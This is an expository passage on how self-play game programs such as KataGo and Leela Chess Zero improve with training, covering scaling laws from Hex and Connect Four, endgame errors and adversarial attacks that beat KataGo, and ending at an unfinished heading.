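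Playing a wider range of opponents reduces the problem. DeepMind based AlphaZero's curves on a tournament among versions of AlphaZero and one outside program for each board game. KataGo's developers choose varied opponents from the program's history to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. Under the Elo formula, a network rated 400 points above another should win ten games for each loss, but the developers warn that the actual ratio may not be exactly that.

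### KataGo

KataGo's g104 run overtook ELF OpenGo with about 50 times less computation, which Wu puts at 1.4 GPU-years against about 74. KataGo then won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo's final network, which makes it about 70 Elo points stronger, give or take 36. The final networks were the same size and KataGo had played about a fifth as many training games, so neither a larger network nor more training games can explain the result.

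The gain came mostly from better methods. AlphaZero's network is trained on who won each game and has to infer from that result alone which part of the board decided it. KataGo's network also learns to predict which player will own each point on the board at the end, so a wrong prediction about one corner leads to a correction for that corner. KataGo also runs a full search on only a quarter of its self-play moves and a quick one on the others. This gives it more finished games to learn from without losing much of the benefit of deep search.

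Wu tested six of these changes by removing them one at a time in two-day runs. Without any one of them, training took between 1.25 and 1.65 times as long to reach the same rating. Multiplying the six factors gives a speed-up of about nine, and Wu suspects the figure is higher because several of the techniques helped more as training went on. One of the six is a set of inputs and shortcuts specific to Go, such as marking stones that a player can capture by force. KataGo therefore begins with more human knowledge than AlphaZero did, although it also learns from random play and uses no human games.

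In a small experiment, Tian and colleagues found that the training method had a larger effect. They trained two 5-block networks for 12 hours, one with AlphaGo Zero's procedure and the other with AlphaZero's, which has no promotion tests. The network trained with AlphaZero's procedure won all 100 games against the other. They suggest that it learned more in that time because no part of the system had to wait for another.

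The next KataGo run, g170, lasted from December 2019 to June 2020 and included further improvements to training. On day 7.5, its 15-block network had a rating of 512, compared with 327 for the 15-block network at the same point in g104. Both runs were using about 28 GPUs at the time, so this gap of 185 points is a fairly clean measure of the better methods. (Zero on KataGo's scale is arbitrary, so these numbers are not comparable with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185.)

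Later in g170, the ratings levelled off. The 40-block network was rated 1,687 on day 117 and 1,690 on day 145. KataGo's developers then divided the learning rate by 3.5 and soon afterwards by 2, and by day 157 the rating had reached 1,919. They had also begun experimenting with outside data after day 117, but they attribute the jump to the learning rate.

A month of flat ratings therefore did not prove that the network had learned all it could. But the further gain came after a person changed a setting, so it does not show that the training loop would have recovered by itself. A simple rule could lower the learning rate whenever progress stalls, though ELF OpenGo's third learning-rate cut suggests that this cannot work indefinitely.

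### The public run since 2020

KataGo's volunteers continued from the end of g170 in a run called kata1. By 2022, KataGo's networks had received more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), about 30 times as much as g104. KataGo's site listed 59.7 million games around the start of 2024. By autumn 2026, KataGo's count had reached 106.3 million games from 1,520 contributors and 958 networks.

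The run has made the program stronger, but the developers also changed the network several times along the way. They moved from a 40-block network to a 60-block one in January 2022, adopted a faster design in 2023 and enlarged it in 2024. In spring 2026, they accepted two strong networks from an outside researcher supported by the company ZhiziGo. The researcher had trained the first mostly on KataGo's public games, but with a different optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes.

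In August 2026, kata1 began switching to transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. A transformer is now its top-rated network. In September, the developers reported that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers' performance, so they expected further gains from fixing those problems.

The developers say the ratings, which come from 2.1 million games between KataGo networks, may be slightly inflated. Both players search the same number of positions, which favours large, slow networks because they get more computing time. According to the site, each doubling of speed may add 150 to 250 Elo points when a player's time is fixed.

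A contributor to the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* advised anyone extrapolating kata1's rating curve to plot it against the logarithm of the amount of data. On that scale, each doubling of the data covers the same distance. The 47 million games added since early 2024 amount to less than one doubling, so even steady learning would look slow when plotted by date.

### Leela Chess Zero

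The open-source project Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) has continued AlphaZero's approach, and its clearest published gain came from a change of architecture. Lc0's *Transformer Progress* compares its strongest convolutional network, T78, with a series of transformers. A convolutional network passes information between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece in one corner needs at least seven steps to reach the opposite corner. A transformer can connect distant squares directly. Lc0's developers also let the transformer learn which squares matter to each other, since a knight's move can be more important in chess than physical distance.

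| Network | Date | Weights (millions) | Operations per position (billions) | Elo relative to T78, without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

BT3 was 179 points stronger than T78 with little more than half as many weights and a third of the computation per position, so its advantage can't have come from size. BT4 had nearly twice as many weights as BT3 and gained another 91 points. The comparison doesn't hold training time and data constant, so some of these gains may have come from more or better training. It also measures the networks without search, and gains may not be equal in full-strength play.

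Results against Stockfish support the same conclusion. In the final of Season 23 of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Leela lost 19 game pairs (two games from the same opening with colours reversed) and won 2. In Seasons 24 and 25, it lost 9 and won 5. But in 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions, and its developers later trained that network largely on data from Leela's games. Stockfish is therefore no longer the independent, hand-written opponent that AlphaZero faced in 2017, so its matches with Leela don't measure either program's progress against a fixed standard.

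### Separating training time from network size

The g170 run comes closest to separating longer training from larger networks, because KataGo's developers kept training a 20-block network after they had introduced a 40-block one. KataGo's ratings for the two are:

| Approximate day | 20 blocks | 40 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 959 | |
| 27.5 | 1,176 | |
| 38.5 | 1,293 | |
| 47 | 1,346 | 1,406 |
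| 64.5 | 1,413 | 1,510 |
| 78 | 1,455 | 1,554 |
| 117 | 1,529 | 1,687 |
| 145.5 | 1,539 | 1,690 |
| 157, after cuts in the learning rate | 1,645 | 1,919 |

Until day 38.5, the 20-block network generated the run's self-play games. It gained 334 points in the 23 days after day 15.5, which is autonomous learning in nearly the strict sense. Its gains were already slowing, from 217 points in the first 12 of those days to 117 in the next 11, even though the developers had increased the number of GPUs from 28 to 36.

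After that, the 20-block network trained on games played by larger networks and gained another 236 points by day 117. The smaller networks that KataGo had used at the start of the run improved even more in this way. The 10-block network was rated −280 when a larger one replaced it in self-play, and further training on later games raised it to 300. Its early rating was far below what a network of that size could reach. But stronger networks had played those later games, so the gain doesn't show how much it would have improved by training on its own.

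The size of the network also affected its strength. On day 117, the 40-block network was 158 points stronger than the 20-block one with the same number of simulations, but it took about twice as long to evaluate each position. If doubling the speed is worth 150 to 250 points, the smaller network would have been about as strong or stronger with equal thinking time. By day 157, the difference had grown to 274 points, enough to outweigh the slower speed. However, part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which the developers had divided by 7 in total for the 40-block network and by only 4 for the 20-block one.

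These histories support the claim that the same network gets stronger the longer it trains, for weeks and in some cases months. The gains shrank, and people often restarted them by changing a setting. Larger networks also seem to end up stronger, but the evidence is less direct because developers usually trained for longer or improved their methods when they enlarged the network. To measure the effects of size and training time separately, researchers would have to train many networks of different sizes from scratch under the same conditions. That would be very expensive for full-size Go or chess, and the experiments that do it use smaller games.

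## How playing strength grows with training compute

Jones's experiment on Hex separates the effects of training time and network size, and all the training took only about 500 hours on graphics processors.

### Two hundred players of Hex

Hex suited the experiment because a larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules, and because no game can end in a draw. Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9. His smallest network had one layer of one neuron (the basic computing unit of a network), and his largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He trained about 200 networks and saved copies of each during training, which gave him 2,800 snapshots to compare.

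The snapshots then played each other, 1,024 games per pair and about 700 million games in all. These results showed only how strong the players were relative to each other, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo as a reference point. To place the snapshots on that scale, he matched the best ones against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and they won as many games as they lost. On the 9×9 board, a player making random moves rates about −2,000.

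On a 9×9 Hex board, the graph shows how far a program's rating is from that of perfect play. Chess and Go lack this reference point, so when a chess program's rating stops rising, nobody can say how far it still is from perfect play.

### One network levels off while the best result keeps rising

In Jones's study, each network's rating follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases, ending in a plateau. Small networks level off far below perfect play. Larger networks need more compute before they start to climb, but they level off higher.

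An invented example shows how these curves combine. Suppose three networks reach the following ratings, counted upward from random play:

| Training compute | Small network | Medium network | Large network | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 500 | 200 | 0 | 500 |
| 10 units | 700 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100 units | 700 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The small network stops improving after 10 units of compute, but the best result for a given amount of compute keeps rising, by 500 points for every tenfold increase. Jones calls the line through these best results the compute frontier. In his data, it is close to straight when compute is on a logarithmic scale, and it ends only at perfect play.

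The claim that AlphaZero keeps improving with more compute therefore holds for the frontier, but moving along the frontier requires someone to replace the network with a larger one. A system that learns autonomously in the strict sense stays within a single column of the table.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a system that automatically replaces its network with a larger one. It starts training the larger network when the current one's rating stops rising, and makes the switch once the larger network scores at least 48% in two successive matches against the current one. An earlier version of the rule compared the networks' errors on stored games, and it promoted a network about 270 Elo points weaker than the one it replaced. The step from a small network to a medium one worked repeatedly, but in a limited trial, a third, larger network only matched the medium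 one's strength. Braun chose the network sizes in advance, so only the timing of each step was automatic.

### The price of a stronger player

Jones fitted one formula to the rising part of the frontier on all seven boards:

Elo = 510 · log₁₀(compute) − 430 · (board size) − 4,400

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, and the formula's maximum is zero, which represents perfect play. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 510 points, while adding a row and a column to the board lowers playing strength by 430 points. Perfect play therefore takes about seven times as much compute (10 to the power 430/510) each time the board grows by a row and a column. The fitted requirement rises from about 10¹¹ operations on a 3×3 board to about 10¹⁶ on a 9×9 board.

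Doubling the compute is 0.30 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30), so it adds about 150 Elo points, which gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.70. Jones rounds this to two thirds, which matches a simple model that the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to him. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. Jones speculates that the number of strategies a network has may likewise be proportional to its compute, with the better strategy winning, but he treats the agreement as a coincidence until someone finds the same pattern in other games.

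The random-number model fits the measured results less closely than the rounded figures suggest. In the model, a player with ten times the opponent's compute loses 1 game in 11, or 9%, while the measured lead of 500 Elo points implies losing only about 5%. Jones also rated the snapshots again by playing each one against a single top player, to check that rock-paper-scissors effects had not produced the pattern. The resulting line was noisier and somewhat steeper, at 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is even further from the model.

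### A straight line in Elo is a power law in strength

The Elo formula is another way of writing the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive number γ for its strength:

expected score of A against B = γ(A) / (γ(A) + γ(B))

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a game to a lottery. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to its strength, γ, and one draw decides the winner. A player's Elo rating is 400 · log₁₀ γ, so a gain of 400 points multiplies its tickets by ten.

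If a player gains s Elo points each time its compute rises tenfold, its strength is multiplied by 10^(s/400) each time, so strength grows as compute to the power s/400. This relation is a power law, meaning that multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies strength by a fixed factor, and s/400 is its exponent. Jones's slope of 510 gives an exponent of about 1.3. The random-number model has an exponent of exactly 1, because a player with twice the compute gets twice as many tickets.

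Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros, physicists in Frankfurt, made this connection in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and looked for power laws in other games. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five on a board with quadrants that rotate. The games differ a good deal: Connect Four offers at most 7 moves at a time and Pentago up to 288. Neumann and Gros trained networks with hidden layers between 4 and 256 neurons wide, six times at each size, and also tried Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds. They found these exponents:

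| Game | Strength against network size | Strength against compute | Best network size against compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pentago | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Oware | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.49 |

The column for network size describes networks trained until more training no longer helped much, although the Oware networks were still improving. The column for compute describes the frontier. An exponent of 0.55 means a gain of 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, less than half of Jones's figure for Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It may be due to the games, or to Jones varying both the depth and the width of his networks while Neumann and Gros varied only the width.

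The figures for Connect Four and Pentago are nearly identical, but Neumann and Gros emphasize the straight lines more than their slopes. They left most training settings at the defaults of a public software library, and better settings could change the exponents. Similarly, researchers revised the first published exponents for language models after adjusting how the learning rate changes during training. The pattern held when Neumann and Gros recalculated the Connect Four ratings using only games against deliberately weakened versions of a perfect solver, and the exponent for network size hardly changed.

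Even when strength grows as a power law of compute, a player has less and less to gain against a fixed opponent. With an exponent of 0.55, a Connect Four player with 10 times its opponent's compute scores 78%. With 100 times it scores 93%, and with 1,000 times 98%. Fogelson and colleagues argue that whether a developer with more compute keeps a lasting advantage depends on whether people care about strength or win rate. Strength may have no upper limit in some games, but a win rate can't exceed 100%.

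### Choosing the size of the network

The exponent in the last column of the table follows from the other two. At the best size for a given compute budget, strength must fit both laws, so size to the power 0.88 is proportional to compute to the power 0.55. The best size therefore grows as compute to the power 0.55/0.88, or about 0.62, which matches the sizes that Neumann and Gros observed on the frontier. Ten times the compute is best used on a network about 4.2 times larger and about 2.4 times as many training positions.

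The strongest network for a given compute budget can still improve with more training. In Connect Four, networks kept improving well after the point at which they were the best available for the compute used, but a larger network could have made better use of the extra compute. Training one network until its strength levels off, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, therefore wastes compute if the only aim is the strongest player for the training budget.

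Larger networks also learned more from the same number of positions. That matters little in self-play, where the program can always generate more games, but it would matter for a robot, because each attempt takes real time.

### Trading training for thinking time

Jones's finished networks also played better with longer searches, so he measured how much training a longer search could replace. He took snapshots of networks trained on the 9×9 board with searches of 64 positions, had them play with searches of 1 to 512 positions, and looked for combinations of training and search that produced the same rating. With ten times the training compute, a player could reach the same rating using about a fifteenth of the compute per move, until its search was down to a single position.

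The trade-off between training and search surprised Jones, who had expected compute to add much less strength when used for search than for training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. But a program trains once and searches on every move, so a program that will play millions of games justifies more training than one built for a single match.

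Jones measured this exchange on one board, and it can't hold indefinitely, because the gains from search run out. Braun's chess network illustrates this at a larger scale. It trained for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, at a rental cost of about $43, and then played Stockfish with different amounts of search:

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
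| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The weights are the same in every row. The first hundred searches add more playing strength than the next 9,900, and the last tenfold increase adds less than a third as much as the step from 100 to 1,000. The smaller gains may be partly due to how Braun ran the longest searches, which examined up to 16 positions at once and so made some choices before earlier results were available.

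### Common positions come first

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, suggest that playing strength follows a power law because of how often each position occurs. Under Zipf's law, the 100th most common item appears about one hundredth as often as the most common one. The law holds roughly for words in a language, and Neumann and Gros found that it also holds for positions in AlphaZero's games of Connect Four and Pentago.

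Most of this pattern comes from the way the game branches. A simple example is a game with seven moves in every position, where players move at random and no two sequences lead to the same position. The starting position occurs in every game, each of the 7 positions after one move occurs in one game out of 7, and each of the 49 positions after two moves occurs in one out of 49. The position ranked around 50th by frequency is therefore about 50 times rarer than the starting position. Real rules and skilled play smooth out these steps in frequency but leave the overall slope much the same.

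A theory proposed for language models derives a power law from how often different tasks occur. It assumes that a network learns separate tasks in order of how common they are, and that each task takes up a fixed amount of the network's capacity. A network twice the size learns twice as many tasks, but the additional ones are rarer, so each doubling removes less error than the last. If the task frequencies follow Zipf's law, the remaining error falls as a power law in network size.

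Neumann and Gros checked the order of learning by comparing the networks' forecasts in Connect Four with a perfect solver's answers. The forecasts were most accurate for the most common positions and got worse as positions became rarer. Common positions are harder because they come early, when most of the game is still ahead, and the solver needs far longer to work them out than it does for the rare positions near the end. AlphaZero's network therefore seems to learn what it sees often, even when it is harder. However, the errors rose smoothly, whereas the theory predicts a sharp boundary between tasks a network has learned and tasks it has not.

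Neumann and Gros also varied the randomness in the trained players' choice of moves, which changed how steeply the position frequencies fell. The exponent linking playing strength to network size changed with that steepness, even within a range where the players chose good moves just as often. This supports a causal link between the frequencies and the exponent. But the networks had already been trained, so the test provides little evidence about whether frequency shaped their learning, and the relation was not the straight line that the theory predicts. They acknowledge that nobody can fully explain how position frequencies lead to Elo ratings.

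### When larger networks play worse

In Oware and checkers, strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In Oware, networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so the fall there can't be explained by networks having already reached perfect play. In principle, a large network can represent anything a small one can, so the large networks had failed to learn something they could represent.

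In their first study, Neumann and Gros suspected that the input format was the cause, because the Oware network received seed counts instead of the zeros and ones used for the other games. In a later paper, they proposed another explanation, based on how the games end. Players remove pieces from the board in both Oware and checkers, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These endings are among the most common positions in training, along with the openings.

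Large Oware networks predicted endings better than small ones but openings worse. That is a poor trade, because even an unguided search can solve a nearly empty board, while a mistake in the opening can decide the game. The largest network's opening predictions had improved earlier in training, then lost part of that gain. Neumann and Gros suggest this is because the correct prediction for an opening changes as the players improve, while for an ending it stays fixed. Earlier research had found that training on changing targets can leave some neurons permanently inactive. The explanation fits their measurements, but they present it as a hypothesis, and the evidence from checkers is less clear.

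They do not expect the same problem in chess or Go, because a game of Go ends with many stones on the board and checkmate can occur while many pieces remain. Still, a larger network does not always play better. In Oware, increasing the network's size made the player worse under settings that had worked well in Connect Four.

### Forecasts tested at a larger scale

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether lines fitted to past results could predict new ones. They used two video games, Starpilot, a shooter, and Craftax, a game of exploration and survival. Their programs learned from the game's score, without self-play or tree search. To calculate Elo ratings, the researchers had two programs play the same levels separately and counted the higher score as a win.

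The frontier was again close to a straight line, rising 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. These slopes are near the 220 for Connect Four, but the methods differ so much that the similarity may be chance. Zheng and colleagues fitted the lines to runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations. At ten times that compute, the forecast was about 40 points too high in Starpilot and about 45 too low in Craftax. At a hundred times, it was about 80 points too high in both, where the predicted rise over the hundredfold increase was 450 to 480 points.

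In Craftax, the last tenfold increase added only about 98 points, less than half the forecast. The shortfall could be the start of a slowdown, or it could result partly from comparing the best of several network sizes with a single size chosen in advance. The largest run still earned 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the previous record, but it used about 34 times as much experience as the record run.

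Average score was much harder to forecast than Elo. A program's score may jump when it learns a valuable trick and barely move while it improves at skills that earn few points. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) had dealt with this problem by measuring a program's performance as the least compute needed to train one that matches it, and also found power laws.

The ranking of network sizes also reversed in Craftax, where a smaller network overtook a larger one at one level of compute and fell behind again at the next. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a change of strategy. The programs first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting once they learned to enter a dungeon, which earns more reward. Replacing one skill with another required little extra capacity, and the smaller network could practise more for the same compute. Zheng and colleagues doubt that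 a single scaling law covers every task.

Something like self-play also produces power laws outside games. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks from random weights. One writes short computer programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The writer earns a reward for programs that extend what the predictor has recently been learning. As compute increased, the predictor also got better at predicting real text, images and music it had never trained on. Again, this is the best result across networks of different sizes, and people used some real data to choose the training settings. The fitted curves level off above zero error because practice on invented programs can't supply facts about the world. The networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and Cowsik and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for larger ones.

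### From small boards to chess and Go

Jones found that results on small boards predicted the frontier on larger ones, and that the error shrank quickly with each board he added to the fit. This is good evidence for extrapolating within Hex, at least up to 9×9. Extrapolating to larger boards is uncertain, and training on them would take far more compute. If each step up in board size kept requiring seven times the compute, perfect play on a 19×19 board, the size used in Go, would need about 280 million times as much as on a 9×9 board.

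A rating equal to a perfect player's does not guarantee perfect moves. The largest Connect Four networks that Neumann and Gros trained came within 10 Elo points of a perfect solver. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, checked their own Connect Four networks move by move and found that 79% of the moves matched a solver's best choice. None of the 60 games was free of mistakes, and the share of matching moves fell to 59% in positions reached by random moves. The solver prefers quicker wins, so some of the mismatches may have been harmless, but others gave away a won position. These networks were not the ones Neumann and Gros trained, and they may have been weaker. A player can also score evenly against a perfect player from the usual starting position while misplaying positions that its games rarely reach.

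Chess and Go differ from the small games in the number of possible positions and the networks that suit them, and chess also differs in how often games are drawn. The estimate that AlphaZero's networks were up to a hundred times too small for their training compute relies on the exponents for Connect Four and Pentago. The lower exponent for Oware also implies that the networks were too small, but by much less.

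DeepMind may also have kept its networks small for a good reason: a larger network can search fewer positions in the same time. When Neumann and Gros gave every Connect Four player the same compute per move, larger networks played better only up to a certain size, which depended on the amount of compute per move.

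## Why the gains slow, and what they miss

A program's rating may stop rising because the program already plays almost perfectly, because the rating scale no longer measures its progress, or because its network is too small to learn more. A rating can also climb for years while the program keeps losing certain kinds of position, because the rating averages over games between strong players, who seldom reach those positions.

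### Limits on improvement

In any finite game without chance or hidden information, every position has a definite result with best play. You can find it by working backwards from finished games. A position is a win if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Programmers have done this for all chess positions with up to seven pieces and stored the answers in databases called endgame tablebases. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for anyone to do the same for the whole game, but perfect play still limits how well any system can play it.

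Chess ratings can flatten well before that limit. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 84% of the games in their 1,000-game match. With that many draws, a player who won all the remaining games would score 58%, a lead of only 56 Elo points. AlphaZero led by about 50, which was already close to the maximum for that draw rate. If 95% of games are drawn, the largest possible lead is 17 points, and at 99% it is less than 4. A stronger player can reduce the number of draws only if its opponent still makes losing mistakes.

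The size of the network sets another limit, as in Hex, where small networks levelled off far below perfect play.

### How far Go programs are from perfect play

A top Go program wins almost all games against people played without a handicap, so those games are a poor guide to its strength. Handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, are more informative because the number of stones needed to make the contest even measures the gap in strength.

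In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. The organisers chose these terms to give both sides a roughly equal chance, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). KataGo won the first game easily. Shin won the second by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, according to 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

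Go players traditionally guess that a top professional would need about three stones against a perfect player. If that is right, and Shin is about even with KataGo at two stones, then KataGo is roughly one stone short of perfect play.

This estimate is very rough, because a player with a 25% chance in each game would win at least two games out of three about one time in six. It also applies only to KataGo at 20 seconds per move, and KataGo would probably play better with more time. The three-stone guess is folklore that nobody can test. It also predates the professionals who learned from AI, and if Shin is stronger than the players it described, the remaining gap is smaller.

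Handicap games also test the ability to come back from behind. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. Programs trained like AlphaZero tend to play badly when far behind, because every move looks almost certain to lose. KataGo plays better in these positions because it also tries to improve the score, but its strength in handicap games may still differ from its strength in even ones.

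A gap of one stone would leave plenty of room for Go ratings to rise. Half a point is enough to win a game, so a player with a very small but reliable advantage can win nearly every time. In chess, a player with a small advantage usually only draws.

### Mistakes in solved positions

Solved positions allow a more exact test. Haque, Wei and Müller, in *On the Road to Perfection?*, checked Leela Chess Zero against tablebases in every nontrivial type of endgame with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They tested one network from near the start of a training run, with a self-play rating of 1,717, and a much later one rated 3,062. Across 20.6 million four-piece positions, the totals were:

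| | Early network | Late network |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without search | 2,061,880 (10%) | 47,581 (0.2%) |
| Mistakes with 400 simulations | 171,936 (0.8%) | 714 (0.003%) |

Training removed about 98% of the network's mistakes, and search removed about 98% of the rest. With three pieces on the board, the network from late in training made no mistakes when it used search. But many four-piece endings are standard material for human students, and more than half of the 714 remaining mistakes came in positions with just a king and a pawn on each side.

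In one position, White had a pawn one square from promotion, and White's king was in check from a rook. Two king moves won, but Leela chose another that only drew, and it took about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move. In another position, the network chose the winning move without search, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations replaced it with a drawing one. The network had overvalued the position after the drawing move, and only a deeper search corrected the error. According to *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), even the strongest network with deep search is still far from solving some five-piece endgames.

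Husna and Müller ran a similar test in Go, using late-game puzzles in which stones that neither side can capture divide the board into separate regions. An exact solver can work out each region separately and then calculate which one to play in first, whereas KataGo evaluates the whole board at once. In 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, White can win by only half a point, so even the smallest mistake loses the game. KataGo found a winning move on these problems 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with a search of 100 visits.

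More search did not reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 visits to 102,400, KataGo's success rate first rose and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, nearly all the visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. In matches against the solver from positions KataGo should have won, it won 91% of the matches from one set and all the matches from an easier set.

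KataGo was better at finding a winning move than at finding the most valuable one. In 345 of the easier positions, it always kept the best possible result, but it chose the move that gained most by the solver's measure only 74% of the time. Husna and Müller suggest that it searches for any win and doesn't learn small differences between moves. This would be expected from training based mainly on who wins, because differences that don't change the winner provide little to learn from. Missing these differences is a problem only in positions where half a point matters.

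Ladders are a simpler example. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, in a zigzag that can cross the whole board. A single stone on the far side can decide whether the capture succeeds. Human beginners learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them. KataGo has less to learn, because its Go-specific inputs already mark the stones a ladder can capture.

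### A week on one hard problem

The 120th problem in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, may be the hardest Go problem ever composed. Early moves can affect play 100 moves later, and experts still do not agree on the answer after years of study. Programs trained on ordinary games, including KataGo after its 19-day run, missed many of the key moves.

KataGo's developers then trained it on this problem for a week, as they described on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. They started about 70% of the self-play games from the problem and kept the rest ordinary to preserve the program's general strength. Most of the problem games began partway through a line from a human solution or from KataGo's own analysis. The developers did not tell the program which moves people thought best, but they adjusted the points awarded to White so that each starting position looked even by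 KataGo's estimate, which meant that only precise play would win.

KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest moves in the human solution, but only in the last few days of training. It also found three new moves. In the best human analysis, Black won by three points, but in KataGo's new line White wins by one or two. Early human study seemed to support the new moves. KataGo's forecasts were still badly wrong in a few lines, and in others it needed tens of thousands of simulations to settle on what seemed to be the right move.

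The same network and learning method could therefore handle most of the problem once the training games included it. But people had chosen the problem and supplied many of the starting positions, so the learning was not fully autonomous. The developers leave open whether KataGo would have got stuck if every game on the problem had started from its first position.

### Why self-play misses these positions

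Self-play trains the network only on positions reached in its own games, and the network learns the common ones best. Random noise can produce an unlikely move, but an unusual formation may need many such moves in a row. If it takes ten moves that each have a 1% chance, the sequence will occur on average once in 10²⁰ attempts.

Leela's mistakes fit this explanation but do not prove it. Haque and colleagues grouped four-piece positions by how many moves it takes to reach checkmate, and the network made more mistakes in groups with fewer positions. However, they counted positions in the tablebase and left counting those in Leela's training games to future work. KataGo's week on the hard problem is better evidence, because the developers changed which positions appeared in training and the program's play improved. But they did no control run, and they call the work informal.

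Both sides in self-play use the same network. If the network wrongly rates a group of Go stones as safe, the player who owns the group won't defend it, and the opponent won't attack it. The game then ends without exposing the mistake, and training on the result may reinforce it.

### Attacks that beat superhuman programs

Researchers can find such mistakes by training an opponent solely to exploit them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an opponent trained this way against KataGo. This attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

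The first attacker used 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo and beat it in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules KataGo uses. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing before it was safe, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

A new attacker trained against this protected version of KataGo exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence, and that confidence often collapses only one move before the capture.

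This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, which took KataGo over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Averaging evaluations in the search does not help, probably because the network makes the same error about the ring in nearly every position it examines.

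The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the program nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and several other programs.

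PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, is misleading. People had been beating top Go programs without a handicap for more than three years before Shin's match, by playing in a way that no strong player normally would. According to 羊城晚报, Shin won the second game differently, by avoiding fights and protecting his lead.

### How a rising rating can hide a losing line

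Suppose a program loses to a particular sequence of moves that comes up in one of every 100,000 ordinary games. Fixing this weakness would raise its average score by at most 0.001 percentage points, which is less than a hundredth of an Elo point and too small to detect with any practical number of test games. But an opponent who knows how to reach that sequence could win almost every game.

A player's exploitability is the most that an opponent could gain, compared with the result of perfect play, by preparing for that player. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. A player can gain hundreds of Elo points without becoming less exploitable, and none of the networks in KataGo's rating games plays like the attacker.

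Longer training can remove some of these weaknesses while leaving or creating others. The researchers tried their attacks on three KataGo networks from different stages of training. The attack that beat the strongest network also worked well against one from about a quarter of the way through the run, but not against a much earlier and weaker one. An attack trained on the earliest network didn't work well against the later two.

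### How self-play can go in circles

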